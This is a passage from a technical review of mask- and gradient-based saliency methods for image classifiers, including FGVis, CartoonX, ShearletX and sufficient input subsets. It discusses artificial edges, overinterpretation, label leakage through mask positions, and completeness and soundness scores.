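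The retinal photographs are a better test because doctors had marked the lesions independently of any classifier. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease from whole-image labels, without showing it where the lesions were. They then ran FGVis on 89 photographs from another collection, in which four experts had outlined four kinds of lesion. A pixel counted as part of a lesion if at least three experts agreed.

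The table gives the percentage of images in which each method detected a kind of lesion that was present. The earlier method uses class activation mapping, a coarse precursor to Grad-CAM, and its developers required a 50% overlap between the highlighted region and the experts' outline.

| Lesion | Earlier method, 50% overlap | FGVis, 50% overlap | FGVis, 25% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 97.2 | 90.5 | 100 |
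| Hard exudates | 93.3 | 81.6 | 94.7 |
| Soft exudates | 81.8 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Small red dots | 50.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 |

Wagner and colleagues base their comparison on the 25% threshold, arguing that the experts' outlines are coarse and the masks are finely detailed. This is reasonable because a mask that traces only part of a lesion might never cover half of its outline. But when both methods are judged at the 50% threshold, FGVis does worse than the earlier method on three of the four kinds of lesion. It does far better on the small red dots, where a coarse map should do worst. This is the strongest result for fine masks, though the measure doesn't penalise marks on healthy tissue. FGVis also highlighted blood vessels and the optic disc, which the experts had not marked, but Wagner and colleagues point out that changes there can also be signs of the disease.

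FGVis gives each colour channel its own mask values, so it can show whether colour matters. On VGG16, the masks for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans mostly kept edges and often lost the original colour. Wagner and colleagues checked this without a mask by rearranging the colour channels of correctly classified photographs so that every channel moved. VGG16 still recognised 83.3% of 21 minivans but only 8.3% of 42 school buses. For 80 ImageNet classes, it failed on at least three quarters of the photographs after the swap, while zebras were unaffected. The swap confirms that colour matters for school buses, as the masks suggested, but it cannot confirm the detail of any individual mask.

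Some of the fine detail seems to come from the network's architecture rather than the photograph. The masks for ResNet-50 contain a regular grid that extends faintly beyond the object. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern in gradient-based maps and suspected that it came from ResNet's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers. Wagner and colleagues left the pattern for future research. If the grid reflects a real difference in how strongly neighbouring pixels affect ResNet-50, the mask is accurate, but readers will misunderstand it if they assume that each mark shows a visible feature of the object.

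### Whether altered gradients create the detail

Several older saliency methods also change how signals travel backwards through a network, and many of them turned out to explain very little. The best-known is guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU. Its maps are crisp and attractive, but Sarpong and Commey recount that they looked much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation therefore failed the kind of sanity check that Phang and colleagues' generators passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as essentially an edge detector. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) notes that the plain gradient passed such checks. The two methods differ only in how they treat negative signals, so a small change to the backward pass can make a map almost useless as an explanation.

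Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods that modify backpropagation and found that seven ignored the network's later layers, which distinguish between classes. One of them gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

For several of these methods, this happens because every layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the signals for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), three multiplications turn them into (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are nearly proportional. With enough layers, the maps for all classes end up the same apart from their overall strength. Guided backpropagation fails in a different way, producing maps that simply resemble the input image, according to a theoretical result cited in *Information-Theoretic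 Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020).

The FGVis rule avoids both of these problems in principle. Whether it blocks a signal depends on the neuron's activation, not the signal's sign. For the neuron with an activation of 1.5 in the table, guided backpropagation turns a signal of −0.4 into 0, while FGVis passes on −0.4. The FGVis backward pass multiplies by the same weights as the ordinary gradient, including the negative ones, and differs only in blocking more neurons. Sixt and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient does not lose the information from later layers.

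There is also some direct evidence that FGVis responds to the class. Wagner and colleagues obtained clearly different masks when they explained two overlapping objects in one photograph, such as a dog and a ball. FGVis uses its altered gradients to choose a mask and does not display them. The unaltered network then classifies the masked image, so anyone can check the mask's effect on the score. But an adversarial mask also changes the score, so this check cannot replace the missing one.

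The remaining concern is that most of the pixels FGVis highlights lie on the object's edges, as Wagner and colleagues report. GoogLeNet might rely on edges, or the bound might favour them because the original photograph's edges activate many neurons. Randomising the weights would help separate these explanations, but Wagner and colleagues did not report such a test, and Sixt and colleagues did not include FGVis in theirs.

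*HyenaPixel* (2024) applies FGVis to several networks and, in addition to the rule, adds noise to the input as a safeguard. The masks for transformers were smoother and denser than those for convolutional networks.

### Masks on wavelet coefficients

Kolek's group leaves the gradient unchanged and instead changes what the mask multiplies. They first rewrite the photograph as a sum of wavelets, which are short ripples of different sizes at different positions, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Coefficients of large wavelets describe broad areas, and those of small ones describe edges and texture. The mask then keeps or replaces these coefficients instead of pixels.

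Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, use averages and differences. For a row of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.5. The left pair is 0.3 below the average and the right pair is 0.3 above it, which gives a coarse contrast of −0.3. The pixels within each pair are equal, so both fine contrasts are 0.

Multiplying these four numbers by any mask values from 0 to 1 leaves the fine contrasts at 0, so the two pixels in each pair always match, and the only possible edge is the one already in the middle. A per-pixel mask with black as the replacement could turn the same row into 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 0, which has two more edges. In a clear sky, almost all the fine contrasts are close to zero, so there is very little that a mask on wavelet coefficients could turn into an adversarial pattern. Fur and gravel have plenty of fine contrast, so they are less protected.

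Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, introduced this idea as CartoonX. Writing h for the coefficients and v for random noise, they replace h with m·h + (1 − m)·v, turn the result back into an image and minimise

average of [P_c(original) − P_c(masked)]² + λ·Σm

This is a form of the preservation task, with coefficients in place of pixels. A penalty on the number of coefficients, usually called a sparsity penalty, replaces the smoothness penalty. CartoonX uses five wavelet scales on an image of 256 by 256 pixels. At the coarsest scale, one coefficient can give a block of roughly 32 by 32 pixels a uniform brightness, while an arbitrary pattern in that block needs about 1,024 coefficients. Smooth areas therefore incur almost no penalty, and fine detail is kept only if it affects the classifier's output enough to outweigh its penalty.

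A CartoonX explanation looks like a simplified drawing, with sharp edges where they matter and blur elsewhere. For a photograph that VGG16 or MobileNetV3 classified as a sports car, CartoonX blurred out an SUV and some dogs. By contrast, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) describes the explanations as rough and jittery when the same kind of search is done over pixels.

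Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on 100 ImageNet photographs by keeping the most relevant coefficients and randomising the others. CartoonX preserved the network's output with a smaller share of coefficients than the pixel-based methods needed. The wavelet representation had no such advantage when they chose the coefficients at random. CartoonX took about 45 seconds per image, compared with 34 for the pixel version, and some of its explanations were impossible to interpret.

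The drawings are also easy to overinterpret. A network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the CartoonX image looks like a man holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network may associate diapers with babies and with that pose. However, the drawing is greyscale and leaves out the noise, while the network received coloured, noisy images during the search. The drawing's resemblance to a baby is therefore weak evidence about why the network produced that label.

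### ShearletX and artificial edges

In their 2022 paper, Kolek and colleagues admit that CartoonX lacked a clear advantage over smooth pixel masks and often left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. Their replacement, ShearletX, makes two changes. It uses shearlets, which resemble wavelets but are long and thin and come in many orientations, so a few of them can describe an edge. It also penalises the total brightness of the explanation, which removes blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need. The search maximises

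average P_c(masked image) − λ₁·Σm − λ₂·Σ|explanation|

where the explanation is the image that the kept coefficients produce without noise. The settings λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 are ones that Kolek and colleagues "found … to work well", so ShearletX has not escaped hand tuning either.

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a shearlet mask has about 3.2 million free values (49 coefficients at each pixel), while a mask with one value per pixel has 65,536. The number of free values is therefore not enough to predict whether a mask will be adversarial, because the patterns those values can create also matter.

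Kolek and colleagues define an artefact as an artificial edge, meaning an edge in the explanation that the original image does not have. Their main theorem concerns idealised images with unlimited resolution and states that

edges(masked image) ⊂ edges(original image)

where an edge consists of a position and a direction. The argument uses the fact that at a smooth place in an image, shearlet coefficients shrink extremely fast as the shearlets become finer, while at an edge they shrink slowly. Multiplying a coefficient by a mask value between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger. The masked coefficients must therefore shrink at least as fast as before, so a smooth place stays smooth.

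The printed proof has a gap because it assumes that computing the shearlet coefficients of the masked image gives back exactly the masked coefficients. This is true when there is one coefficient per pixel, but shearlets are redundant, so different sets of coefficients can produce the same image. The theorem may still hold, since fine shearlets affect only a small neighbourhood, but the proof would need an extra step.

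The companion theorem for wavelets is wrong as stated. It covers any orthonormal basis of wavelets that are each confined to a limited area, including Haar wavelets. In the Haar basis, a smooth ramp of four pixels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, has an average of 0.5, a coarse contrast of −0.2 and two fine contrasts of −0.1 each. Removing the fine contrasts gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, which replaces three equal steps with one jump twice as large. An idealised ramp likewise becomes a staircase. The theorem therefore also has to require that the wavelets are smooth. In the CartoonX experiments, Haar wavelets had already produced images made of large squares, while smoother wavelets had not.

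Since real images have limited resolution, Kolek and colleagues also measured artificial edges directly. Their hallucination score is

number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original ÷ number of edge pixels in the original

An explanation that adds 50 edge pixels to an original with 5,000 scores 0.01. They write that very few artificial edges are visible at about that level. To reward explanations that keep little of the image, they also divided the share of class probability retained by the share of image information retained. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 5% of the information scores 18. They measured information in three ways, including the total brightness of the remaining pixels.

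They compared four kinds of mask using a ResNet-18 and 500 ImageNet photographs. The smooth masks were those of Fong and colleagues, with an area of 20%. WaveletX is ShearletX with wavelets in place of shearlets.

| Mask | Artificial edges | Probability kept per unit of information |
|---|---|---|
| Free pixel mask | Extremely many | Highest when entropy measures information |
| Smooth pixel mask | Almost none | Below ShearletX on all three measures |
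| WaveletX | Few | Below ShearletX on all three measures |
| ShearletX | Few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | Among the best on all three measures |

The ranking was similar for smooth masks of 5% and 10% and for a MobileNetV3 network. This is one of the few experiments to compare unrestricted and smooth masks on the same images, and it confirms that unrestricted masks add structure. In one photograph of a barn, the unrestricted mask created a second, artificial barn. ShearletX removed most of this added structure without a smoothness penalty, although smooth masks still had the fewest artificial edges.

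The measures favour ShearletX to some extent. The hallucination score uses an edge detector built from shearlets, which Kolek and colleagues chose because it was more reliable than a standard detector. A smooth mask with a fixed area of 20% must keep that much of the image even if the classifier needs less, which puts it at a disadvantage when the score rewards keeping little. A detector of visible edges may also miss the faint patterns that make some adversarial masks hard to notice.

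A mask can also create a new picture without adding any edges. Erasing most of the lines from a dense scribble can leave a face, even though every remaining line was in the original. The theorem allows this, and the hallucination score would be zero. Kolek and colleagues show a photograph of hangers that a network misclassified as a crab, and the ShearletX explanation looks like a crab. The network had already made this mistake, so the explanation may well show what caused it. But the search might also be able to assemble a crab from the lines of a photograph in which the network had detected no crab. Running the absent-class test on ShearletX would show whether it can, but Kolek and colleagues do not report one.

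ShearletX is also slow. With MobileNetV3, it took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for smooth masks, 8 for WaveletX and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. The mask doesn't rank most of the coefficients it rejects, so insertion and deletion curves are a poor way to evaluate it. On 50 images, its insertion curve rose faster than the other methods' curves, then collapsed when the test began restoring unranked coefficients. When Kolek and colleagues instead ranked pixels by their brightness in the explanation, ShearletX had the best insertion curve on two of three networks, but not the best deletion curves.

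### Later methods that need no mask search

Most of the more recent wavelet methods don't optimise a mask, so they avoid the search that can exploit the classifier. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies one of them, the wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM), to aerial pictures of rooftop solar panels. WCAM masks regions of the wavelet transform according to a preset sequence and estimates how much of the variation in the output comes from each region. Like RISE, it needs no gradients.

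*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presents WaFR, a method that adapts the size of the masked regions to the image. WaFR divides a large image into 16 squares and replaces one at a time with a coarse version of its contents. It then splits the squares that change the score most into quarters and repeats the process. If it splits at most k squares at each of ℓ levels, the search needs no more than 17 + 4kℓ runs of the classifier. For an image 8,192 pixels wide, with a smallest square of 16 pixels and two splits per level, the search takes at most 73 runs, compared with 262,145 for testing every small square separately. WaFR then uses a further 127 random masks to rank the areas that the search left undivided, with a sparsity penalty on both patches and Haar coefficients.

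WaFR can therefore find small pieces of evidence without giving every pixel its own mask value. Danese and colleagues hid a small checkerboard in artificial scenes, and the method's highest point fell on it at least 99.5% of the time in images up to 8,192 pixels wide. On lymph-node microscope slides of more than a billion pixels, its ranking of tumour areas scored 0.949, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The next-best method scored 0.922, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the search can miss evidence that appears in several places. Removing one copy barely changes the score, so the search would never divide the square that contains it.

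Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient. The raw gradient fluctuates sharply at fine scales, so their method, WAM, still smooths it somewhat by averaging either over noisy copies of the image or along a path from an empty image to the full one. With an EfficientNet on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the path version scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion, compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM. Their main comparison includes only gradient-based methods, so it doesn't show whether WAM improves on ShearletX or smooth masks.

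Kasmi and colleagues used WAM to add up the importance of each wavelet scale over 1,000 ImageNet explanations. They did this for an ordinary ResNet and for three ResNets trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. The ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than any of the other three. This supports the claim that smooth masks hide detail that ordinary networks use. It also suggests that much of this detail is the kind that adversarial examples exploit.

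## The case for taking scattered pixels at face value

If ordinary networks rely on fine detail that means nothing to people, accurate explanations of them will look like nonsense too. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) defend such explanations in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They did not want to "bias extracted rationales towards human visual priors", because doing so can mislead users into thinking that a network works as intended. By the same reasoning, a smoothness penalty may hide the fault that an explanation should expose.

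Carter and colleagues say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. Unlike an overfitted network, which does poorly on new images, an overinterpreting network can do well on a test set because the meaningless pattern occurs there too. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists tend to place in the picture when they already suspect cancer. A person can recognise a ruler, but the patterns that Carter and colleagues found are scattered pixels with no recognisable content.

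### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced sufficient input subsets in *What made you do this?*. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class probability at or above a threshold τ when all other pixels are set to the dataset's average colour. Finding one is the preservation task with an on-or-off mask, one value per pixel and no smoothing. They chose preservation partly because they thought the deletion task could produce adversarial artefacts.

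The search, called backward selection, starts with the whole image and hides one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal leaves the probability highest. For example, a hypothetical network looks for a cat in an image of four pixels. A and B each show an eye, C shows a whisker and D shows the background. The probability of "cat" is 0.98 when both eyes are visible, 0.93 when the whisker is visible but at least one eye is hidden, and 0.10 otherwise. In this example, τ is 0.9.

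| Visible pixels | Hide A | Hide B | Hide C | Hide D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | D (tied with C) |
| A, B, C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | C |
| A, B | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | A (tied with B) |
| B | – | 0.10 | – | – | B |

The search then restores the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ. B alone gives 0.10, and adding A gives 0.98, so the subset is A and B.

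This subset is minimal in that neither pixel can be removed, but it isn't the smallest sufficient subset, because C alone gives 0.93. The search hid C early, when the eyes made it redundant. To find further subsets, the full procedure hides A and B and searches again, which finds C. It then stops, because D alone scores below the threshold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Carter and colleagues computed only one subset per image, so each subset they report may be one of several.

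Even for a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, backward selection needs about 525,000 runs of the network. For an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels it would need about 4 billion, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. A single backward pass gives the slope of the class probability with respect to every mask value. The search then hides the 100 visible pixels with the lowest slopes, whose removal should raise the probability most or lower it least. It repeats these steps about 900 times, then restores the batches in reverse order as before. The search checks the final subset by running the network on it, so the subset is certain to be sufficient, but it may be larger than the one the slower search would find. The slopes also don't account for how the 100 pixels in a batch affect one another.

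Both versions discard irrelevant pixels, but they first hide pixels that count against the class, because doing so raises the class's probability. The search is therefore an optimiser, like the gradient searches that produce adversarial masks.

### What the retained pixels can do

On CIFAR-10, with τ at 0.99, the average subset covered 2.4% of the image for a ResNet20, 2.5% for a ResNet18 and 2.2% for a VGG16, or between 22 and 26 of the 1,024 pixels. These averages include only the images that each network already classified with at least 99% confidence (between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 test images). Networks often overstate their confidence, so Carter and colleagues also rescaled the outputs to make confidence match actual accuracy. The average subset then grew to 2.9% for ResNet20, 3.5% for ResNet18 and 8.3% for VGG16, although only 23 images still reached the threshold for VGG16.

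Carter and colleagues tested whether such pixels carry real information by training new networks on them alone. In every training and test image, they kept only the last 5% of pixels left by backward selection, about 51 per image. As a control, they also trained networks on images that kept a random 5% of pixels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
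|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Whole images | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Whole images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The new networks lost almost no accuracy when they had only the selected pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset, not just a sign of one network's overconfidence. In the random control, a network trained on whole images does no better than chance on 51 random pixels, but one trained on random pixels classifies about half the test images correctly. Even an arbitrary 5% of an image therefore contains considerable evidence that a network can learn to use.

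People classified the sparse images much less accurately than the networks did. Four participants classified 100 test images that the networks had recognised correctly with at least 99% confidence. They averaged 19.2% accuracy with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people shown whole images score roughly 94%. The participants saw no training images, so the fair comparison is with the networks trained on whole images, which were not trained on sparse ones either. Those networks still classified the selected pixels with over 92% accuracy.

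The ImageNet results are weaker. An Inception-v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, the subset lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and for a traffic light it lay in the sky. The pixels clustered near the borders of the photographs, and Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But their batched search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower search had found pixels elsewhere for the same networks. They reply correctly that both sets of pixels are sufficient, but this doesn't show that the network uses either set when the whole photograph is visible. In the four-pixel example, the whisker is sufficient but has no effect on the output while both eyes are visible.

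Retraining also shows a smaller advantage on ImageNet. A new Inception-v3 reached 71.4% accuracy with the selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% with a random 10%, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole images. However, the true class was among the network's five best guesses more often with the random pixels (85.4%) than with the selected ones (83.7%).

Carter and colleagues then looked for networks that overinterpret less. An adversarially robust network, trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, still produced subsets that looked meaningless, though they show only example images for this network. Averaging the outputs of five ResNet18 networks worked better. This ensemble raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and had larger sufficient subsets than its members. They attribute this to each member relying on different patterns, so the visible pixels have to be enough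 for several networks at once.

Input dropout, which hides a random 20% of pixels during training and testing, also enlarged the subsets. It lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images by 1.0 to 2.6 points, but raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions. Carter and colleagues treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people classify larger subsets more accurately. The subsets may also have grown because a network trained on images with missing pixels should respond less erratically when pixels are removed, which leaves fewer quirks for the search to exploit.

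They also found that subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, which should have made those subsets larger, because fewer pixels can be removed before the probability drops below τ. This is good evidence that small subsets are associated with real mistakes, whatever causes them.

### Evidence in the data or a quirk of one network

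The result that is hardest to reconcile with taking the pixels at face value comes from the same paper. Carter and colleagues took the 5% pixel subsets that one ResNet18 had selected and classified with 94.8% accuracy, and showed them to other networks trained on whole images. A second ResNet18, which differed only in the randomness of its training, classified 25.8% correctly, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%. These networks were trained on the same photographs and were about as accurate on whole images, so most of the effect of the selected pixels was specific to the network that selected them.

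Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the class, and that each network learns to rely on different ones. They stress that, unlike an adversarial example, a sufficient subset consists of unmodified pixels. But a flat colour covers the other 95% of the image, and the search chose which pixels to leave visible so that the score stayed high. We would also expect an adversarial mask to work much better on the network it was made for.

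The retraining experiment is their best answer to this objection, since a quirk of one network should not help a new network classify unseen images. They also trained new networks on pixels selected by a different architecture, and accuracy stayed high for every pairing. They conclude from this that the subsets "did not contain model-specific features". That is hard to reconcile with the transfer result unless the new networks learn something that networks trained on whole images could not have learned.

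| Pixels selected by | Accuracy of the selecting network on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels, and hardly at all on which network learned from them. A new ResNet20 reaches 94.88% with 51 pixels (5% of the image) selected by a ResNet18, more than two points above the 92.52% that a ResNet20 reaches when trained and tested on whole images. This gain makes sense if the selection reveals what the ResNet18 predicted, because a new network that learned to recover the prediction would end up with the ResNet18's accuracy. It would be very strange if the selected pixels were only a small sample of the photograph's evidence. The pixels selected by VGG16 fit this explanation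 less well, since the new networks score about a point below VGG16 itself.

As a precaution against leakage, Carter and colleagues selected pixels that support the *predicted* class rather than the true one, so that the selection would not give away the right answer for a misclassified image. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this precaution works on average, because a selection computed from the image alone cannot make the true label more predictable than the whole image does. But their proof assumes an ideal predictor. A ResNet20 is not ideal, so it can still benefit from a selection that encodes a more accurate network's predictions.

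Jethani and colleagues also prove that selecting for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. They illustrate the general danger with a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance. The effect was milder in the CIFAR-10 networks, whose average confidence in the predicted class was higher on the selected 5% than on the whole image by 3.5 percentage points for ResNet20, 1.6 for ResNet18 and 1.2 for VGG16.

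### How positions can encode the label

The pixels a selection keeps can reveal the prediction through their values, for example if blue pixels are kept whenever the prediction is "ship". They can also reveal it through their positions, in which case the values hardly matter. There are about 10^87 ways to choose 51 of 1,024 positions and only ten classes to distinguish, so even a slight regularity in the positions could be enough.

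Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, which studies methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses which pixels to keep, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the L2X method reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping a single pixel. No single pixel can identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and chosen a pixel position that the predictor had learned to associate with that digit.

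Backward selection can still encode the class in the locations of the pixels it keeps, even though the selecting network was trained on whole images and never adapted to a predictor. If that network's biases lead the search to different places for different classes, a new network trained on the results can learn that pattern. Jethani and colleagues make this criticism of ROAR, an evaluation method that also retrains a classifier on masked images.

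Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much a mask can contribute. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image, and let I stand for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

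The left side is all the information the masked image contains about the class. On the right, the first term is what the masked image adds once the mask is known, the second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. When a flat colour fills the hidden pixels, anyone can recover the mask from the masked image, so the third term is zero and all of I(C; M) counts towards the result as if it were evidence in the pixels.

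In their example, a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good mask covers the object, so a new classifier can solve the task by checking which side has the hole, without using any of the object's pixels.

### Controls for positions and values

The most direct control is to train a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white pictures without the original pixel values. Rong and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, using masks from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and several variants of each. A ResNet-18 trained only on the masks reached almost 80% accuracy in the best case, compared with 85% for their classifier on whole images. For these methods, pixel positions alone could account for most of a retrained network's accuracy.

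Rong and colleagues did not test sufficient input subsets, and Carter and colleagues do not report a mask-only control for their subsets. The random-pixel control can't replace one, because its positions are unrelated to the class. It shows how much 51 arbitrary pixels reveal, but not whether the selected pixels do better because of their values or their positions.

EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a classifier on randomly masked images and then gives it the selected pixels. Positions in the random masks carry no information about the class, so the classifier has no opportunity to learn a code. Accuracy on the one-pixel MNIST masks fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under this test. Carter and colleagues could have run a similar test, because they had already trained networks on a random 5% of pixels. They report how these networks performed on random pixels and on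 whole images, but not on the selected pixels. A score close to 95% on the selected pixels would show that their values are informative in themselves, while a score nearer 50% would suggest that the retrained networks had relied on positions.

A high EVAL-X score would still leave doubt about the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes "explanations" of text classifiers that use only the classifier's predicted label and select words statistically associated with it. On a dataset about films, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, and the test did not flag them as a code. EVAL-X can thus detect a code in the positions of the selected values, but not whether the classifier used the values themselves.

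Another remedy is to make the hidden pixels hard to detect. Rong and colleagues fill each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using a weight of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and add a little noise. Their full evaluation method, ROAD, tests the original classifier without retraining it. They ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with flat-colour filling and retraining, and rose to 0.61 with the new filling. On Carter and colleagues' images, this filling would have to reconstruct 95% of each picture from scattered points, so some of the retained positions might remain visible.

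Later work still treats leakage as a problem. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids holes by adding a known trigger to an image and using the mask to restore the clean pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes ROAD among its tests on ImageNet for the same reason.

Using larger blocks instead of scattered pixels does not remove the problem. Jethani and colleagues also tested L2X on distinguishing enlarged hearts from normal ones in chest X-rays, with a selector that had to choose whole blocks of pixels. The images were split almost equally between the two diagnoses, and L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked its explanations last among the four methods compared.

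## Whether smoothing makes an explanation truer or only tidier

Fong and Vedaldi smoothed their masks so that the changes to the image would resemble ones that could happen to a photograph. Carter and colleagues object that this imposes human expectations on a network that may not share them. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, accept the objection but still defend smoothing. In their view, a mask's tidy appearance is no reason to trust it, because a mark that looks like an artefact to a person may be relevant to the network's decision. They ask whether the method that justified the network's label could also have justified a wrong one. If so, finding a mask for "cup" is poor evidence that the network recognised a cup.

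In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove any false one. For a saliency method, the statement is "the network assigns this label to this image", and the mask is the proof. Wagner and colleagues' absent-class test checked for false proofs of one very unlikely class per image. Gupta and colleagues turned completeness and soundness into a pair of scores for any method that ranks pixels by importance.

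### Completeness and soundness

Let P be the probability that the network gives a label on the whole image. The method produces a map for that label, and G is the map's score on the insertion test, with grey instead of blur in place of the hidden pixels. The two scores are

completeness = min{max(G, ε₁) / P, 1}

soundness = min{max(P, ε₂) / G, 1}

Completeness is low when the network assigns the label a high probability but the map does not justify it. Soundness is low when the map makes the label look more probable than the network's output does. The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ keep tiny probabilities from dominating the scores. Gupta and colleagues get one figure per method by taking the lowest score over all labels for each image and averaging these over the images.

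In an ordinary insertion test, a method scores better the higher G is for the network's chosen label. Here, G should ideally match P for every label, including those the network rejects.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph that their network labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They compare their method, under strong and weak total variation (TV) penalties, with Phang and colleagues' mask generator. They use only these two labels and set both thresholds to zero.

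| Method | G for "desk" | G for "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong TV (weight 0.01) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weak TV (weight 0.001) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

Weak TV produces the most convincing "desk" mask, so a user who looked only at the masks for that label would choose it. But its "computer" mask raises that label's average probability to 0.29, more than twice the network's own 0.13, which gives a soundness of 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. With strong TV, the masks for both labels give probabilities close to the network's own. Phang and colleagues' generator has perfect soundness because its mask is unconvincing for either label, so soundness means little unless completeness is also high.

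### Why restricting the mask can help

With a linear classifier, an unconstrained mask can be chosen to justify either label. Suppose an image has twelve pixels whose contributions alternate between +3 and −2, for a total of +6. The classifier predicts one label if the total is positive and the opposite label if it is negative. Masked pixels contribute nothing.

| Pixels kept | Total | Label supported |
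|---|---|---|
| All twelve | +6 | Original |
| The six positive pixels | +18 | Original |
| The six negative pixels | −12 | Opposite |
| Any four neighbours | +2 | Original |
| Three neighbours, starting with a negative one | −1 | Opposite |
| One negative pixel | −2 | Opposite |

The free mask can support either label, but a mask that must keep four neighbouring pixels can support only the label the classifier predicts. The last two rows show that keeping neighbours together is not enough, because a very short run can still support the wrong label.

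Gupta and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 generalises this example. It covers a linear classifier with d inputs, where the input and the weights are both vectors of length 1 and no single coordinate of either is much larger than the rest. The margin γ is the least by which the total favours the correct label. On a row of pixels, a binary mask with a TV of at most 2 can keep one unbroken run. The theorem states that, after a random shuffle of the coordinates:

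- with probability 1 − δ, there is a run of length on the order of (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) that supports the correct label;
- with probability 1 − δ, no run of length on the order of (1/γ²)·log(d/δ) supports the wrong label.

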